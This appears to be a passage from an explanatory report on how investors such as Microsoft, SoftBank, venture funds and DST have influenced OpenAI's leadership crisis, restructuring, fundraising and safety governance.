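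Some investors also considered suing the board, as Tong, Hu and Godoy reported in *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO’s abrupt firing*. Venture firms feared their stakes would become worthless if Altman went to Microsoft, according to Mathews (2023) in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*. These investors are not known to have sued. A lawsuit would have been hard to win, because investors had agreed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns.

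Thrive had more practical leverage because it was about to lead a purchase of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Press reports said that Altman's removal put the deal in doubt, so employees stood to lose money if the board refused to reinstate him.

Microsoft, unlike the venture firms, could hire OpenAI's leaders and staff. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), Nadella announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft. Microsoft was willing to hire the rest of the staff too. In messages that Heath described in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, an OpenAI executive estimated that paying employees for their OpenAI equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including the vested shares of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director.

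More than 90% of OpenAI's staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever had supported the firing but changed sides. He later testified that he did so because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed", which suggests that the risk of losing the staff mattered more to him than investors' complaints.

Microsoft also had a say in who joined the new board. GeekWire, a technology news site, described messages from 21 November in which Altman discussed candidates with Microsoft executives:

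- Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined.
- Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought that Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was too risky a choice. Summers joined anyway.
- Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. She joined the board later.

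Nadella testified in 2026 that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Microsoft also received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024. No venture fund is known to have received one.

The threat by OpenAI's staff to leave was probably the main reason Altman returned, and Microsoft's job offers made that threat credible. It is hard to tell how much the venture investors added, because they wanted the same outcome as Microsoft and nearly all the staff. An investor of DST's size could have joined the lobbying, but it could not have offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff.

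### Funding conditions and the attorneys general

In the next two funding rounds, investors made part of their funding conditional on a change in OpenAI's structure. According to press reports at the time, the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in October 2024 came as convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. The notes would convert if OpenAI removed the caps on returns and became a for-profit company outside the non-profit's control. If this did not happen within two years, investors could take their money back or renegotiate the price.

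The March 2025 round had a tighter deadline. If OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year, SoftBank could reduce the $40 billion total to as little as $20 billion.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure that would have given investors most of what they wanted. The for-profit arm would have become a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit would have held shares in it without controlling it.

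Elon Musk asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit. The judge refused in March 2025, in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a charitable purpose. But she agreed that using the public's money to fund a non-profit's conversion into a for-profit would cause serious harm, and she offered an early trial.

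The attorneys general of California and Delaware were a bigger obstacle because they oversee charities in the states where OpenAI is headquartered and incorporated. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. The October restructuring gave investors ordinary shares and removed the caps on their returns, including Microsoft's, as GeekWire noted. The Foundation kept the power to appoint the directors.

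SoftBank paid the rest of its commitment in December 2025, and no investor from the October 2024 round is known to have asked for its money back. Investors evidently preferred holding uncapped shares in a company they did not control to taking a refund.

The effect of the funding conditions is less clear. OpenAI finished the restructuring about nine weeks before SoftBank's deadline, and the risk of losing up to $20 billion would have been a strong reason to hurry. But OpenAI also wanted a simpler structure to help it raise more money later, so it might have removed the caps anyway. The attorneys general's influence is easier to see, because OpenAI publicly dropped part of its plan after talking to them.

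A small investor in the October 2024 round would probably have benefited from the same conditions as everyone else, even if larger investors had negotiated them.

### The autumn 2026 funding round

In autumn 2026, investors influenced OpenAI mainly by holding back. The company cut its fundraising target by a third, to about $20 billion, and its valuation by about 11%.

Investors were frustrated by OpenAI's unclear finances and worried about how fast it was spending, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). In September, OpenAI had told them to expect annualised revenue (usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had said a month earlier. Some backers were also annoyed that OpenAI presented its lower valuation as a benefit to them, according to *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid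 doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026).

OpenAI responded that its annualised revenue had risen 70% in the third quarter, and it forecast that revenue would triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027.

Investors' complaints were only part of the reason for the cut. AI stocks were falling, and at the end of October the Nasdaq was 7.8% below its 6 October record, according to Dina. Some investors would probably have reduced their commitments even if they had been happy with OpenAI's management.

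There are no reports that investors demanded changes to OpenAI's research, safety rules or leadership in return for their money. Axios' *Musk vs. Altman is about what we don't already know* (2026) cited an earlier report that some shareholders privately doubted whether Altman should lead the company through its stock market listing. Altman was still chief executive at the start of December.

OpenAI pressured investors too. Faisal reported that a financial adviser described "lots of arm twisting" to get existing investors to take part. A fund that wants good access to future deals may find it awkward to refuse.

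The shortage of money could still affect OpenAI's plans. Its operating loss was about $13.5 billion in one quarter, more than the $11 billion it had secured in the round by the start of December. An operating loss can include non-cash costs, such as staff shares, so OpenAI may be using up cash more slowly than this suggests. Borrowing is also difficult because OpenAI has no official credit rating. If it cannot raise enough, it may have to accept a lower valuation or spend less on computing, but there is no evidence yet that this round has caused a spending cut.

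### OpenAI's request that investors avoid rivals

OpenAI has also tried to influence its investors. During the October 2024 round, it asked them not to fund five companies, according to *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (Hu, Tong and Cai, 2024). Anthropic, Musk's xAI and Safe Superintelligence develop large language models, and Perplexity and Glean make AI search products.

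The request was not legally binding and did not cover investments OpenAI's backers had already made. Venture investors often avoid funding direct competitors, but a list of named companies was unusual. Clark noted in *Will OpenAI’s Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* that investors were increasingly backing several AI developers to spread their risk.

Altman gave a different account in a sworn statement, which the US District Court quoted in its March 2025 order. He denied telling anyone in the October 2024 round that they had to avoid competitors in order to invest. He said OpenAI had told certain investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. Altman said this was standard in the industry and prevented misuse of the information.

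Musk's side argued that the request was an illegal boycott. xAI's finance chief said that one OpenAI investor had refused to back xAI because of it. The judge found the evidence too weak to justify an order against OpenAI, partly because xAI had raised over $11 billion, including from some of OpenAI's own investors. She did not decide which account of the request was true.

Both accounts could be partly right, since an informal request can go further than the written terms. OpenAI had considered a stricter condition before. According to a message that Heath published, Brockman planned in October 2022 to ask Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, to join a share sale on condition that he not invest in competing developers of large models. Altman's denial covered only the October 2024 round.

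The difference between the accounts matters for DST because it backs several AI companies. If Reuters described the request accurately, DST could have kept its stake in Safe Superintelligence, which it bought shortly before the request, but its later investment in Anthropic would have gone against OpenAI's wishes. Under Altman's version, DST could have kept its OpenAI shares and invested in Anthropic, at the risk of losing access to confidential information. It might have kept that access too, because "non-passive" usually describes investments that come with a board seat or similar influence, which DST has said it does not seek.

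By 2026 the request was clearly not keeping investors apart, since OpenAI and Anthropic shared several backers.

### How DST has used its votes

In an open letter that the technology news site Recode published in November 2017, Yuri Milner wrote that DST had asked for no board seats at Facebook and Twitter and had assigned all its votes to the founders, because it thought they knew best how to run their companies. He called this approach central to DST's philosophy.

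Milner wrote the letter after the reports about VTB's money in DST's Twitter investment, so he had a reason to emphasise how little control DST had. But Facebook's listing documents support his account of the Facebook deal. They show that agreements with DST and other shareholders helped give the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, about 57% of the votes, although he owned about 28% of the shares.

An investor that gives up its votes can make a company's founder harder to challenge. This would have much less effect at OpenAI, because the Foundation appoints the directors. If DST owned OpenAI shares and assigned its votes to Altman, he would gain a tiny fraction of the shareholder vote.

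DST would also own far less of OpenAI than it once owned of Facebook for the same money. In 2009 it paid $200 million for 1.96% of Facebook:

| | Facebook, 2009 | OpenAI, March 2026 | OpenAI, current round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | About $10 billion | $852 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| Stake that $200 million buys | 1.96% | About 0.02% | About 0.016% |
| Cost of a 1.96% stake | $200 million | $16.7 billion | $24.5 billion |
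| $200 million as a share of the money sought or raised | All of it | 0.16% | 1% |

DST raised $4 billion for its main fund in 2021. Even the entire fund, invested at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, would have bought less than 0.5% of the company.

### Whether investors shape OpenAI's priorities

One view is that investors shape an AI developer's priorities however many votes they hold, because the developer has to keep raising money. Microsoft is the best example. A filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted by Heath, said that Microsoft's board approved a first investment of $2 billion but the company invested only $1 billion. According to the filing, Microsoft hoped the smaller sum would push OpenAI to sell products. Microsoft later said that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its product team to meet the target.

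These claims come from the opposing side in a lawsuit, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want revenue. Still, a revenue target tied to $10 billion would influence almost any company's plans.

The opposing view, that small holders can only buy, decline or sell, better describes an investor like DST. If DST declined to put $200 million into the current round, OpenAI would have to find 1% of the money elsewhere. Investors can force a change when many decline at once, as they did this autumn, but no single small fund controls whether that happens.

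A small investor can sometimes matter through personal relationships. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder, was an early backer of OpenAI and sat on its board from 2018 to 2023. Altman wrote in 2022 that Hoffman had supported OpenAI when no one else would and had been "instrumental" in getting the first Microsoft deal. That kind of help made more difference when OpenAI had few backers and little money, so a new investor would find it much harder to become as important now.

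### Influence on safety decisions

No known source credits a minority investor with a specific safety decision, such as delaying a model or requiring another test. Microsoft came closest to having a formal role, because it reviewed some models with OpenAI through a joint safety board. But Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that Altman had not told the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the joint board's review. Press reports said that Microsoft had run the test.

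Investors may have had an indirect effect through the 2023 crisis. OpenAI's directors had earlier considered adding an AI safety expert to the board, and the candidates included the researchers Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that Altman helped cause a deadlock over the idea and generally proposed people with more commercial experience. Toner and McCauley then lost their seats as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

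None of the directors Nadella suggested had a safety background. GeekWire reported that when he was asked why at the 2026 trial, he said he had not thought safety was the problem. OpenAI did not add an AI safety specialist to the new board until Zico Kolter joined in August 2024.
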